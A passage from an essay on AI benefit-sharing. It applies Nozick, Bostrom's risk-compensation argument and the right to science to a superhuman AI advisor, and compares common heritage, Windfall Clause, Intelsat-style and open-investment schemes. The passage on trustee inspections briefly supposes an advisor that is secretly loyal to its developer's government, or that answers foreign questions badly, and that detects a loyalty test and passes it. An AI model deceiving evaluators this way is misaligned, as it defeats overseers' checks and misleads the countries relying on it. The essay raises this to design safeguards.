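2. A holder has made something its own that others would otherwise have been free to use.
3. This leaves non-contributors worse off.
4. The holder must therefore compensate them or give them access.

Nozick illustrated the proviso with the only waterhole in a desert. Nobody may appropriate it and charge whatever they like for the water. The same limit applies to someone who owns one of many waterholes if all the others dry up, even though the owner is not at fault. This limit is part of the property right from the start, so letting thirsty people drink does not override the owner's rights.

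He contrasted this with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on the researcher's own terms. Patients may die, but the researcher has not made them worse off by depriving them of anything, since they can obtain the same chemicals. Nozick thought somebody else could even buy up the whole supply of the drug without violating the proviso. He also denied that a right to life is a right to whatever one needs to live. In his theory, ownership depends on how the owner came to control the thing, not on other people's need for it.

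A holder will naturally compare itself to the researcher, since it made the advisor and nobody had one before. The comparison is accurate for the vaccine. A country that cannot get the holder's vaccine is no worse off than if the holder had never existed, so on Nozick's theory it has no claim, however many people die.

One difference is that the researcher's chemicals are cheap and plentiful, whereas an advisor needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a holder that buys most of them makes them scarce for everyone else. But other people manufactured the chips, and if Nozick allows someone to buy a drug's whole supply from its maker, he presumably allows the same with chips.

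The gas importer is a harder case because it ends up worse off than before the advisor existed. It pays $10 a unit instead of $8 and loses $40 million. Nozick would still reject its claim. His proviso excludes losses that someone suffers when another person acquires materials and competes with them, and the exporter was always free to wait until February. The proviso is therefore much narrower than a rule against making other people worse off. One may think it too narrow, since the intuition behind the waterhole example is that property should not leave outsiders poorer than they would have been without it. Under a broader proviso, the importer would have a claim to its lost $40 million or to some restraint on how the exporter uses the advice, but that would not entitle it to put questions to the advisor.

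Even on Nozick's terms, a holder could end up in the same position as the owner of the waterhole. Nozick held that a patent must not stop people who invent the same thing independently from using or selling it. Suppose the first holder's government, perhaps for good safety reasons, uses treaties, threats or a cutoff of chips to stop every other country from building an advisor. Even non-contributors who could never have built one would then lose the chance to buy answers from a second holder or download a published model. The proviso would require compensation for that loss.

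Nozick proposed limiting patents to roughly the time others would have taken to make the same invention. His proposal also suggests when the holder of the first superhuman advisor would start to owe non-contributors something. If a second advisor would have appeared after a year, the first holder owes nothing for that year. After that, it owes them what competition would have provided, which would be answers at roughly a competitive price.

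If an advisor gives better advice than hydrologists and epidemiologists at a fraction of the cost, countries may stop training these experts, and after thirty years they would depend on the holder for work they once did themselves. This resembles Nozick's second desert case, in which every waterhole but one dries up, and he thought the proviso might limit what the remaining owner could charge. However, the countries would have chosen to let their expertise lapse, and Nozick made an exception for an owner whose waterhole survived only because of special precautions. A holder that had warned its customers to keep their experts would have a stronger case for setting its own prices.

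Nozick's proviso supports fair prices or compensation in particular circumstances, but not a general share of revenue or a role in management. It does not depend on the common heritage doctrine and fits badly with it, because Nozick starts from things that nobody owns. It also reverses the usual order of claimants by putting richer countries ahead of poorer ones. If somebody stopped Norway from building an advisor it could have afforded, Norway would have lost more than Mali.

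### Everyone bears the risk

Bostrom's common good principle would have superintelligence benefit everyone and serve widely shared ideals. As worded in *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of a reading group on his book, it does not mention risk. The link between danger and reward comes from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, and their reasoning is roughly this:

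1. Building a superintelligence puts everyone alive in some danger.
2. Most of these people have no part in the project and have not consented to it.
3. Those who endanger others without their consent owe them compensation for the danger, even if nothing goes wrong.
4. So everyone should receive a share of the benefits if things turn out well.

Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still bears a share of the risk. They generalise the third premise into a "Risk Compensation Principle". Courts usually award damages after harm has happened, but this does not work if the victims are dead or the culprit cannot pay. Both would be true if an advisor wiped out humanity, so the girl could only be compensated for her exposure to the risk.

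An advisor that only answers questions may be less dangerous than the systems Bostrom and colleagues had in mind, which could replace almost all human labour. Bengio's proposal for a Scientist AI rests on that hope. Such an advisor would still pose some danger, because people could act on its answers and because one intended use of Scientist AI is to help build more intelligent systems.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the best objection themselves, in a note. People constantly impose small risks on one another, and much of this is useful. If innovators had to pay for every risk they created but got no credit for benefits to other people, they would face worse incentives than if both the risks and the benefits were ignored. An advisor that cured malaria might lower the girl's overall chance of dying young, despite the risk it imposed on her, and then it is not clear that she is owed anything.

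However, a holder can deduct benefits such as the malaria cure from what it owes her only if she receives them, and a non-contributor is asking to receive them. The risks are also one-sided. Drivers endanger each other about equally, and each gets to use the road, but nobody in her village endangers the lives of an AI company's staff.

Suppose the holder must compensate everyone for the risk of building the advisor, that this risk is a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a life is worth $1 million, far less than rich governments assume when they regulate traffic or pollution. The holder would then owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion for eight billion people, which is about the whole world's output in 2017. No developer could pay this before starting, so a law requiring full payment in advance would amount to a ban. If the holder could instead pay later out of its profits,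 people would bear the risk of death first and be paid only if the project succeeded.

The argument could lead to three different demands. A right to ask the advisor questions fits the danger least well, because its value to a non-contributor doesn't depend on how much risk they bear, and opening the advisor to everyone could make misuse more likely. Advice about the danger itself is an exception. If a holder exposes someone to a new kind of pathogen or cyberattack, that person has a strong claim to know how to defend against it.

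Compensation suits small risks, and people accept it from airports and power stations. For large risks it seems wrong. Nobody may play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, even after promising the stranger a generous payment if the gun does not fire. If the danger is that serious, the people exposed to it have reason to demand a halt, and a share of the profits is no substitute. The premises do not establish how large a risk must be before a halt is the right demand.

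Bostrom and colleagues list both safety and speed among the things a good policy should provide, and do not argue for a halt. They point out that someone who hopes to live long enough for superintelligence to extend their life may want it soon. People exposed to the risk will therefore disagree. A dying man in the girl's village might gladly accept a 1 per cent risk that her parents would refuse on her behalf. Since one decision has to bind them both, their most plausible claim is to a fair part in making it.

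Of the five arguments, shared risk is thus the best one for giving non-contributors a part in management, particularly in decisions about whether to build the advisor and what safety tests it must pass. It also supports a share of revenue, equal for each Norwegian and Malian because they face the same danger. The argument would hold even if the advisor were entirely private property, so it does not depend on the common heritage doctrine. A government that built a dangerous reactor beside a border would owe its neighbours the same consideration, even though they would not own the reactor.

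### The right to science

The remaining argument has a basis in existing law. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, makes a similar right binding on them. An argument for access to an advisor could then take four steps:

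1. Everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.
2. An advisor's discoveries are benefits of scientific progress.
3. States must secure this right for their own people and cooperate so that people elsewhere can enjoy it too.
4. A state that controls an advisor must therefore help people in non-contributing states benefit from its discoveries.

The fullest account of the right is the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). The committee monitors the Covenant, and its comments carry weight but do not bind states. The comment counts both scientific knowledge and the products of science, such as vaccines and fertilisers, as benefits. It also finds a right to take part in science and in decisions about its direction, partly because the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Universal Declaration say "participate" where the English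 text says "share".

The second premise is open to question. The committee counts knowledge as science only if it rests on critical inquiry and people can test it. Knowledge based solely on authority does not qualify. If an advisor predicted without explanation that a dam would fail in March, a government might be wise to believe it but would be relying on authority. If the advisor also gave data and a method that engineers could check, its answer would be science. So the right probably covers explained answers better than unexplained ones, although the advisor itself might still count as an application of science.

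A holder's lawyers would focus on the third premise. Each state's duties under the Covenant are mainly to its own people, and it may fulfil many of them gradually, to the maximum of its available resources. When it discusses other countries, the committee says that benefits "should be shared, with due incentives and regulations", which resembles the promise of equitable sharing for the seabed. But the article that contains the right to science also protects the material interests of authors, and the committee accepts that private research and patents can serve that right. The United States, where many of the leading developers are, never ratified the Covenant, as Bostrom and colleagues note, although China did.

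Yet some of the duties are more specific than the general promise. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says states have a core duty, to be met as a priority, to ensure access to the applications of science that are critical to health and other social rights. It says states must regulate the multinational companies they control, including their conduct abroad. It also says the right can be enforced in court.

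A government may restrict the right only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves the general welfare and leaves the core duties intact. If several measures would achieve the aim, the government must choose the least restrictive. In June 2026, an American order cut off all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Fear of cyberattacks is a legitimate reason to restrict a model, but a ban that also stops a foreign doctor from asking about a rare infection looks broader than necessary if filters could block only the dangerous questions. A party to the Covenant would have to show that filters could not do this, but the United States is not a party, so the treaty does not require it to.

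The committee's main remedy for expensive medicines would also work badly. Under a compulsory licence, a government lets another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. This helps because the patent application describes the invention, so the manufacturer has information about what to make. An advisor's weights are secret, so a licence to copy them would be useless to anyone who did not already have them. Licences could still help with the advisor's results, if the holder patented a drug that the advisor had designed.

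The right to science supports a claim to answers about health, food and similar needs, and to some say in the direction of research, but not to a share of revenue. It does not depend on the common heritage doctrine, and it avoids one of that doctrine's weaknesses because it belongs to individuals, so a government that hoarded its country's share of answers would be violating it. Norwegians and Malians have the same right, but Norway would more often have already fulfilled it for its people than Mali would.

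### When only aid is left

Suppose that all five arguments fail for some country. The holder has not endangered it or taken anything from it, it lies outside the treaties, and its people are simply poor. They may still have a moral complaint if the holder ignores them. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do it. Most people find this too demanding when it means giving away much of their income, but a holder would have to give up far less. If $10 of computing time produces advice that stops a cholera outbreak, the holder could hardly justify keeping the $10.

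Bostrom and colleagues distinguish this kind of generosity from compensation for risk. They call it "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They argue that if superintelligence made the world extremely rich, it would matter little whether a state gave away 0.1 per cent of its income or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could provide everyone with $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings.

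Aid on this scale would be worth far more to most non-contributors than anything they have ever received from the seabed. But the holder would choose what to give and could stop giving it. It would probably answer questions about cholera, but it would have little reason to help a poor country bargain with the holder's own mining companies. Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to make the generosity reliable. Many actors could each keep some influence over the future, or at least one extremely powerful actor could happen to be generous. A non-contributor that depends on the second has no other safeguard if the holder's next government is less generous.

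## What would a common heritage regime for an advisor look like, and would its holders accept it?

A treaty could turn the holder's generosity into fixed duties. Most parts of the Law of the Sea Convention's mining regime have a counterpart for an advisor: a trustee, a reserved half, a public company, technology transfer, a royalty and a restriction to peaceful use. Some of these would work better for an advisor's answers than they did for seabed nodules, but others would meet much stronger resistance than they did in 1982.

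### The trustee

The International Seabed Authority manages minerals that no state owns. An advisor would already have an owner and would be subject to the laws of the country where it runs. So a treaty would probably have to let the holder keep ownership and give the trustee a permanent right to part of the advisor's time, much as a village can have a right to walk across a farmer's field. The trustee would divide that time among countries, check that the holder delivered it, and keep users' questions secret.

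Voting rules would be contentious again. In *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, Bräuninger and König (2000) tried to explain why some of the 149 states at the seabed talks opposed the Convention. They assumed that governments judge a voting rule by the decisions they expect it to produce. In their model, a state uses other countries' views on mining to work out which coalitions are likely to form. It then estimates how often it would be on the winning side and how often its vote would be decisive. The model accounts for the main industrial countries' refusal in 1982, and gives some support to the idea that the separate chambers of 1994 succeeded because they gave groups with similar interests a collective veto.

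The trustee's council could copy those chambers, with one for holders, one for countries that supply chips and machinery, and one for everyone else. But in the seabed council, it takes three investor states to block a decision. If only one country had an advisor, it would be the only member of the holders' chamber and could veto any decision. The treaty would therefore have to fix the size of the reserved share and how it is divided, and leave the council only matters on which a deadlock would do little harm.

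Speed is a new problem, because somebody has to decide within minutes whether a question about a virus is safe to answer, and an assembly of 193 states cannot do that. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares managing fast-improving AI to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement because it cannot be run by issuing regulations. He also doubts that an international project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets. Both points favour a small trustee with narrow tasks.

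### Half the hours

Suppose that an advisor can run about 42 copies of itself at once. This gives it 1,000 hours of working time a day, and the treaty reserves 500 of them for the world's 193 UN member states. Three rules for dividing the 500 hours produce very different results:

| Rule | State with 18% of the world's people | State with 1% | State with 11,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.6 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
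| By population | 90 hours | 5 hours | About 2 seconds |
| Half equally, half by population | 46 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.3 hours |

The mixed rule comes from a formula for dividing profits in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

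Equal shares among states would give the smallest ones nearly a second a day per inhabitant, compared with about six millionths of a second in India. Division by population treats people equally, but it could leave a small state with two seconds a day, which is too little for a government to do much. If the state could save up its time, it would have about 15 minutes a year. Several small states could also pool their time and take turns. Unlike the seabed formula, which adjusts for income, none of the three rules considers need, so Norway would get as much as a poor country with the same population.

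Someone also has to pay for the hours. If the advisor costs $10 billion a year to run, a state with an equal share of the reserved half would owe $26 million a year, which Nauru could not afford. If the holder paid, the reserved half would cost it $5 billion a year, whereas a seabed miner lost only a surveyed site that it was not yet working, so the old complaint about subsidies would be stronger. A compromise would charge states for the reserved half according to the UN's budget scale. The smallest contributors, which pay 0.001 per cent of the UN budget, would then owe $50,000 a year each, while a country that pays a fifth of it would owe $1 billion.

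The seabed rule that the miner divides and the Authority chooses could work well here. The holder could load the same model onto two equal banks of machines, and the trustee could draw lots each morning for which bank to use. A holder that put a weaker version on one bank would have an even chance of having to use it itself. Drawing lots removes the weakness of the seabed version, in which a miner who knew the ground better might predict the Authority's choice. The holder could still cheat by making the model recognise foreign questions and answer them badly. The trustee could remove the sender's name, but the origin of a question about Mali's cotton crop would be hard to disguise.

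### Asking second and being overheard

Two countries may get unequal value from equal hours with the advisor if one goes first. Suppose ten mining licences go on sale. The best is worth $100 million more than its price, the next $90 million, and so on down to $10 million, but only the advisor can tell which is which. The holder and a non-contributor each have one hour with the advisor and enough money for five licences. If the holder goes first, it buys the best five and gains $400 million, leaving the non-contributor with $150 million. If they asked together and picked in turn, the first to pick would gain $300 million and the other $250 million. Drawing lots for the first pick would even out the remaining difference over time.

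A country can lose even more if the holder sees its questions. Say a small state wants to lease its port to a shipping company from the holder's country. The company would pay up to $50 million a year. The government asks the advisor for the lowest offer it could afford to accept, and the advisor answers $30 million. If the holder reads the answer and tells the company, the company will offer $30 million. The state may then lose $20 million a year because it asked, and would have been better off without access to the advisor.

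Who consults the advisor first matters little for advice on vaccines or leaking pipes, but it matters for bargaining and investment. For those uses, a treaty that promised only a number of hours with the advisor would leave out much of what makes the hours valuable. The treaty would also need rules on who goes first, who can read the exchange, and whether a non-contributor's copy is as recent as the holder's.

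Even a private answer could be biased, because a developer might train its advisor to favour the developer's own government when interests conflict. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project's members would set limits on the model's design to prevent loyalty to any single country or person. The trustee's inspectors could check for such loyalty by putting the same dispute to the advisor from each side and comparing the advice, though a model that detected the test could pass it and still give biased advice afterwards.

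### A public operator

The main reason for an Enterprise is that a country without a ship can't use a reserved mining site. That reason doesn't apply to an advisor, because almost any government can use an hour of advice. A public company that built its own advisor would also be extremely expensive for its larger owners. According to Forethought, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Under the Convention's original formula for the Enterprise, the smallest contributors would each lend $5 million of that without interest and guarantee another $5 million, while a country that pays a fifth of the UN budget would have to lend $100 billion and guarantee the same amount.

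Many governments would have more trouble knowing what to ask and carrying out the advice. A modest public operator could employ engineers, doctors and translators to help them. It could also spend some of the reserved hours on problems that many countries share, such as cholera or crop disease, and publish the answers. The American objection to financing a competitor would mostly no longer apply, because this operator would compete with nobody. It would apply again if the operator sold commercial advice to fund itself, as the Enterprise was supposed to sell metal.

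The operator should also start work without a further vote. When President Clinton sent the United Nations convention to the Senate in 1994, the State Department wrote in its accompanying letter that the United States and a few allies could block the decision to activate the Enterprise. A treaty could avoid such a block by requiring the operator to start on the same day as the advisor.

### Copies of the advisor or only its answers

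Compulsory transfer of technology angered the mining companies most in 1982, and a duty to hand over an advisor's weights would give a holder better reasons to object. Stolen weights, unlike a licensed mining machine, could help people anywhere to design a weapon. If all 193 states had a copy and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 86 per cent.

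Supervised access to answers avoids most of this danger. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how developers can let people use an AI system, usually over the internet, without giving them the software. The developer can then restrict dangerous uses and stop users from modifying the system to get round the restrictions. Mining companies had no such option in 1982, because nobody could use a collector without having the machine itself. A holder could satisfy a duty to advise while keeping its trade secrets, although rivals could still train their own models on the answers, which is known as distillation.

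In Shevlane's scheme, the developer decides who may ask what. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead, and sorts users by whether they are learning, exploring or doing frontier work. An international trustee could run the tiers for the reserved hours. If the holder ran them, it could reject any awkward question as dangerous, such as one from a poor country about the holder's mining companies.

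Supervised access also makes it easy to cut a country off, as when the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Downloaded weights don't have this weakness. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, gives this as the reason Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. But those models still run on chips from abroad.

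The trustee would need a way to respond to a cutoff. Bostrom suggests a switch to protect foreign investors from confiscation, and a treaty could also use it to protect the reserved hours. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed six messages, any four countries could stop them. The remedy is blunt because stopping the advisor would also cut off hospitals that relied on it. A holder preparing for a dispute could also build new data centres without the switch.

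### Royalties and military use

Miners objected in 1982 to paying $1 million a year before they had produced anything. A royalty on sales avoids this because it starts only when the holder has customers. If the holder sold $50 billion of advice a year, the 6 per cent rate that MIT proposed for nodules would raise $3 billion, or less than 40 cents for each person in the world. But the holder might keep the most valuable advice for its own investments or diplomacy, which would produce no sales to report. For each hour that it used the advisor itself, the holder could instead owe 6 per cent of the hourly price that outside customers pay.

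Some developing countries might want protection from the advisor, as cobalt and copper exporters wanted protection from seabed mining. India and the Philippines earn a lot by selling office work and professional services abroad, and cheap superhuman advice would undercut them. A cap on answers, like the old ceiling on seabed nickel production, would harm everyone who needed advice. Compensation from the royalty would be better, provided the treaty fixed the amounts.

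Peaceful use was easy to accept for the seabed, but it might be the hardest term to agree on for an advisor. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how armed forces set up separate satellite systems for secret traffic, which helped Intelsat remain mainly commercial. Military and civilian uses of an advisor would be harder to separate, because the same system can plan both harvests and invasions. Bostrom adds that very fast economic growth could upset the military balance even if nobody asked the advisor a military question.

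A holder would almost certainly refuse to let a trustee limit its own military questions. If the limit covered only the reserved hours, the countries with the least power would be the only ones to give up military advice. They might accept this, just as most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them, but they would have reason to ask for something in return. Enforcing the limit also conflicts with confidentiality, since somebody has to read a question to know whether it is peaceful. An automatic filter under the trustee's control could refuse forbidden questions without showing them to the holder. The holder would then have to trust the filter with questions about pathogens and cyberattacks.

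### What could non-contributors withhold?

In 1982 developing countries could trade navigation rights for seabed terms. Other countries also had leverage in the Intelsat negotiations, because the United States needed them to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, in a body where each nation had one vote, and to allow ground stations on their territory. An advisor that answers over the internet doesn't need reserved satellite frequencies or foreign ground stations.

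Some countries do control things that a developer needs. The Netherlands makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, and Taiwan makes the chips. Forethought lists the threats that countries could make against an American project, including withholding equipment, selling it to China, closing their markets and forbidding their citizens to work on it. But a country with such leverage would probably use it to join the project. The proposal therefore makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members. It leaves Taiwan out at first to make Chinese participation more likely. The countries with the most to withhold would then become contributors, and those left outside would lose their strongest potential allies.

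South Africa has the strongest case for leverage among the rest. Adams (2026), in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*, points out that it has about 88 per cent of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which parts of the chip and data-centre supply chains need. It also has Africa's largest data-centre market, worth $2.16 billion in 2024. Microsoft was spending 5.4 billion rand there, and Adams wanted the government to set minimum terms for foreign computing projects above 500 million rand (about $30 million), but the draft policy set none. SAIIA reports that the government withdrew the draft in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated.

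The metals probably give less leverage than the 88 per cent suggests, because reserves are metal still in the ground. An export ban would hurt South African miners long before chipmakers ran short, because carmakers use much of the world's supply in exhaust systems and chipmakers could outbid them for what remained. Control over land, power and government contracts seems more useful, but other countries have these to offer too. Africa has about 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to SAIIA, while the United States and China together have roughly 86 per cent.

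Buyers could have much more power by acting together than alone. Suppose the advisor sells $50 billion of advice a year and each of 100 poorer countries buys $100 million of it. If one of them refuses to buy until the holder accepts the treaty, the holder loses $100 million, far less than the $5 billion cost of the reserved half. If all 100 refuse, it loses $10 billion. For BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, SAIIA considers collective bargaining more realistic than common rules. But the holder could break a boycott by offering a few members a discount, and every member would go without the advice while the boycott lasted.

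Rivalry between holders may help more than a boycott. The United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone, and its allies did not force it to share. Forethought attributes the decision to share largely to the Cold War, because the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. When that rivalry ended, American support for Intelsat, the shared network, weakened, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. China and the United States now compete for some of the same countries. Adams cites reports that Huawei was offering African customers DeepSeek's model with its own cloud services, in some cases at prices more than 90 per cent lower. If either country got far ahead, it would have less reason to offer good terms.

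### Agreeing before the winner is known

As with lunar mining, rivals have a reason to insure each other while nobody knows who will win, but that reason weakens as one of them pulls ahead. Suppose two rivals expect the winner's advisor to be worth $10 trillion, and the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser $1 trillion, the leader's expected gain falls by $400 billion, from $7 trillion to $6.6 trillion, but it can count on at least $1 trillion. At a 95 per cent chance of winning, the same agreement lowers the leader's expected gain by $900 billion and insures it against only a 5 per cent chance of losing.

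Mali gains little from this logic. Its chance of building the first advisor is practically zero, so its promise to share the winnings is worth nothing to the other two, who can insure each other without including it. Signing early would help non-contributors only if the rivals wanted their support for some other reason, or cared about fairness while it still required little sacrifice.

Reaching agreement early is also difficult. Bräuninger and König's model assumes that states already knew their positions on mining when they chose the voting rules, and countries with leading AI companies now have a similar idea of where they stand. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* examines Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada after coastal states extended their fishing zones, and argues that early uncertainty worsened domestic disputes over dividing the gains. Sharing can be attractive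 when nobody knows who will win, but the parties have more to argue over if they are also unsure what the rules will produce.

Intelsat's founders dealt with this by signing temporary terms in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project, and promising to negotiate permanent ones later. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, but important decisions needed at least another 12.5 per cent from other members. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent, so American votes alone could not overrule any country.

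The delay favoured the allies because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. An advisor's holder might grow stronger each year, especially if the advisor helped build its successor. Forethought's draft calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner, but by then the holder might not need anyone's agreement. Non-contributors would do better with temporary terms that stayed in force until all sides agreed on new ones, though even those would bind the holder only while it feared the consequences of breaking them.

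### Sharing without common heritage

Other proposals would share the benefits of advanced AI without claiming that mankind owns it. The Windfall Clause of 2020 relies on a company's promise, Forethought's Intelsat model on membership and good behaviour, and Bostrom's Open Global Investment on buying shares. They differ from a common heritage regime in why outsiders get anything and in what could stop it:

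| Scheme | Basis of the claim | What outsiders get | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common heritage | Common ownership | Reserved hours, royalties and a vote | The holder leaves or breaks the treaty |
| Windfall Clause | A company's early promise | Money, once profits are enormous | Profits stay low, or the holder hides them |
| Intelsat model | Staying out of the race | Some profits and paid access | Members declare a country in bad standing |
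| Open Global Investment | Buying shares | Dividends, and votes with some shares | A government freezes or heavily taxes the shares |

The Windfall Clause paper illustrates how payments could rise with profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the company earned $2 trillion, it would owe $209 billion, or about $26 per person. Because the early rates are low, signing costs a company little. But the clause would not give anyone access to the advisor, and a poor country would have difficulty enforcing it against the company.

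Forethought's draft reserves 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, which must not attack members or train very large models without permission. On profits of $1 trillion a year, each country would receive about $260 million plus $6 for every inhabitant. That is almost $24,000 a person in a state of 11,000 people, but less than $7 in India. Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the models and would receive a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty.

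Control is much less widely shared. Major decisions, including those on good standing, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent, just over two-thirds in total, so all other countries combined could not block them. Forethought accepts that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to limit American control. It also expects many of the specific terms it proposes to be wrong.

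Bostrom's plan needs no treaty to begin. One or more AI companies would sell shares around the world, and the host government would promise not to seize them. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare this plan with an American national project. The coefficient measures inequality from zero, when everyone has the same, to almost one, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership probably scores about 0.90 to 0.92, and an American project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any would score 0.96. The comparison supports open investment over an American monopoly, but a Malian farmer with no savings would get nothing under either. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could buy a large stake, making Norway a contributor.

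Bostrom suggests that charities or a UN-controlled fund could hold shares for people too poor to buy them. If somebody pays for the shares, this comes close to common heritage through ordinary company law. A reader on the website LessWrong objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors who had increased the danger to everyone. A fund for poor countries would not answer that objection, because it would leave those investors' gains intact.

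Bostrom's best argument concerns enforcement. Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute. In 1946 it cut Britain off from nuclear technology that the two countries had developed together, despite a written wartime agreement to keep cooperating. By contrast, the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, including foreigners' property. A share in the company might therefore protect a country's money better than a treaty, but it would do less to protect access. The order of June 2026 took no one's shares, yet it stopped foreigners from using the models.

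*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out options for sharing computing power and other resources, access to AI systems, or money. Its reasons for sharing include economic development, countries' wish to control their own technology, and the sharing country's diplomatic interests. A holder can act on any of these reasons without accepting that other countries own part of its advisor. This makes GovAI's approach easier to accept than common heritage, but a holder that shares for diplomatic reasons can also stop when its interests change.

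### What governments have offered

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first full session for Geneva in July 2026. Its subjects include the gap in AI capacity between countries, but it excludes military uses and cannot impose duties on anyone. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". A trustee with a right to half an American advisor's time would be a clear example of what he opposed.

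The United States has endorsed sharing on voluntary terms. In February 2026, it and China were among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (full text in Bhavsar (2026), *AI Impact Summit 2026*). They recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources for all countries, but they only "take note" of a charter on spreading those resources, which they call voluntary and non-binding. They describe nearly every other initiative in the declaration as voluntary too.

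China has done more to create institutions. In July 2026 it and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents it as a step towards making AI an international public good. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The United States stayed away, according to SAIIA.

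President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centres, and help for 30 countries in using a Chinese weather-warning system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. The training places come to fewer than eight a year for each of 130 developing countries. The Convention requires seabed miners to provide similar training, which was one of its cheapest duties. Xi's pledges do not include a fixed share of computing time or guaranteed access to China's best models, and SAIIA reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their strongest systems to themselves.
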